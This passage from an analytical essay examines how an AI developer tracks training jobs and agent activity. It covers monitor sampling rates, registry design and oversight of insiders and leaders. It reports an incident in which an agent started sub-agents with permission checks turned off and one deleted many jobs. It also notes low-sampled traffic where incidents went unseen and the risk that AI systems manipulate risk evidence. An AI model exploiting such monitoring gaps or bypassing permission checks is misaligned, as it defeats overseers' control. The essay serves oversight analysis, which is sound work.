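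An agent that works through a researcher's account will normally appear in a tracker under that researcher's name, so the record may not reveal whether a person or a program made a choice. Anthropic also monitors the agents themselves by having other models read samples of their activity. These are the rates in its August 2026 report, as rud.is summarises them:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor read |
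|---|---|
| Reasoning by agents that used common agent software | All |
| Reasoning in other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by agents in common coding software | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the company samples requests independently at that rate and an agent makes 100 of them, there is about an 18% chance that a monitor reads at least one. Random sampling has an advantage over a declared record because the agent doesn't choose which requests the monitor reads, but only for traffic that the monitoring system covers.

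One incident in the report happened outside that system. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted many jobs. People learned of the deletion from the missing jobs rather than from a monitor. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

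The incident was probably an accident, which is partly why it is useful evidence. The employee's unlogged use coincided with access to some of the company's most sensitive machines, so the omission wasn't random. If an agent had created an unregistered model there instead of deleting jobs, it would not have raised a comparable alarm.

Coverage has since improved. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company's after-the-fact monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally starting agents with weaker protections.

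If similar AI models launch the jobs, summarise the logs and look for suspicious entries, their mistakes may also coincide, as they can with two dependent lists. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence in a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. In that case, the scheduler's own records would be more useful than an agent's summary of them, because ordinary software writes them for a practical purpose.

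Another kind of check examines a model's outputs. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that tests whether answers in its production service come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also signs all model outputs in its internal traffic, and the signatures had already exposed one harmless fault. If the company put M3 into service in place of M2, a check of this kind could reveal the substitution, but it would not help establish how either model was trained.

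### The case against compulsory registration

The reconciliation steps would be unnecessary if no job could start without an entry. Researchers have reasonable objections to such a rule.

Much research consists of quick tests that lead nowhere, and requiring a form before each one would slow the work and discourage people from trying things. People who resent the rule might also file empty entries, like the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face.

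**Clutter.** If every failed test has an entry, a colleague looking for the right version of `invoice-reader` has to search through thousands of them.

A central registry would show anyone with access, including a thief, which datasets and methods the company considers promising. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included separate compartments for sensitive assets and limits on who can see training techniques and settings. A registry that every employee could search would undermine those compartments.

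These objections are strongest against forms that people have to fill in, and weaker if the platform automatically records a minimal entry with the job identifier, account, times, machines, code version and files the job read. Google's hosted build system signs its builds with detailed provenance by default, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that users didn't have to change their behaviour. Automatic policies also let thousands of Google's teams comply with its development rules with little extra work.

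The company can then reduce clutter by showing only named models in ordinary searches, while still keeping every entry. Confidential projects can have entries that most staff can't open, or that give a dataset's hash in place of its name. An auditor could still count the jobs and the GPU-hours without learning what the project was for. The company could ask for a written purpose only for jobs above a certain size, as long as smaller jobs still get the automatic entry. A small fine-tuning job can matter as much as a large one, because it may remove a model's safety training or add customers' data.

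The main burden shifts to the platform team, which has to add the recording to existing training workflows. Stricter controls also reduce productivity. When Anthropic built prototypes of highly secure work environments, it spent most of the effort measuring how large that loss would be. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, though by October it planned to use isolated environments for some systems that serve models.

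The case for an automatic minimal entry is strong because it takes researchers almost no effort and gives the company a total against which to measure coverage. Requiring written descriptions is harder to justify, except for large jobs and sensitive data, because people can comply by writing text of little value.

### One insider compared with the leadership

A researcher who acts alone controls few of the records that a job leaves behind.

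| Evidence about a job | A researcher acting alone | Leaders who direct the job |
|---|---|---|
| Run in the tracker | Chooses whether it exists and what it contains | Can tell the researcher what to register |
| Scheduler accounts and storage logs | Usually can't change them | Employ the people who maintain them |
| Bill from an outside cloud provider | Doesn't control it | Don't control it, but decide who sees it |
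| Knowledge of colleagues | One may notice and ask | Several must know, and any of them may report it |

Ordinary separation of duties works fairly well against a lone researcher. If one team operates the scheduler, another keeps the logs, and a second person approves access to weights, hiding a job requires control over records that belong to several teams. Skilled insiders remain a difficult case. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, which covers its more capable models. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

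The same controls do much less against leaders. If leaders decide to keep a project out of the registry, they may tell the employees who would normally query the missing record not to. The registry can then be complete by the company's own definition, because someone with authority has exempted the project. SLSA has the same limit, since it does not cover dishonest producers.

Anthropic's policy acknowledges the problem in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI could replace their research staff, companies have controls or monitoring strong enough to keep any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around internal rules on using the company's models. It also mentions unauthorised changes to models as a risk. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, and it does not explain who would review the records of a job that the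 chief executive had ordered.

Records constrain a company's leaders only if someone they don't control can check those records. So far, companies have mostly selected the evidence that outside reviewers receive. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public. A reviewer in this position can test the reasoning and find contradictions, but can't easily discover a project that nobody mentioned. METR has had closer access to Anthropic's monitoring system, which one of its staff spent three weeks testing in February and March 2026. The tests found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

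In a letter about the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected to the company's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. The office argued that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic may have good security reasons for withholding them, but it could still let an independent reviewer examine them in confidence.

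To check whether an internal registry is complete, an outside evaluator would need the scheduler's raw accounting records, the hardware inventory and the cloud bills. The evaluator, rather than the company, would also have to choose which jobs to examine. The company could also send the evaluator a daily hash of the whole registry. Like a transparency log, these hashes would expose later changes but not jobs left out from the start.

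Cloud bills are especially useful because another company issues them. They become less useful as developers build their own data centres, where one organisation owns the machines, operates the scheduler and keeps the registry. Anthropic's roadmap mentions its own growing data-centre construction. An evaluator of such a data centre would have to rely on chip purchase records, electricity use and site inspections.

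Employees are another source of information, because a large training job needs several people to prepare data, keep machines working and interpret results. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and added a way to make informal inquiries. Such channels carry information outside the leadership only if somebody independent receives the reports.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards independent checks. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on the evaluators' funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026. How much this helps in checking lineage will depend on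 whether the evaluators can compare the registry with the scheduler's accounts themselves or receive only the company's summary.
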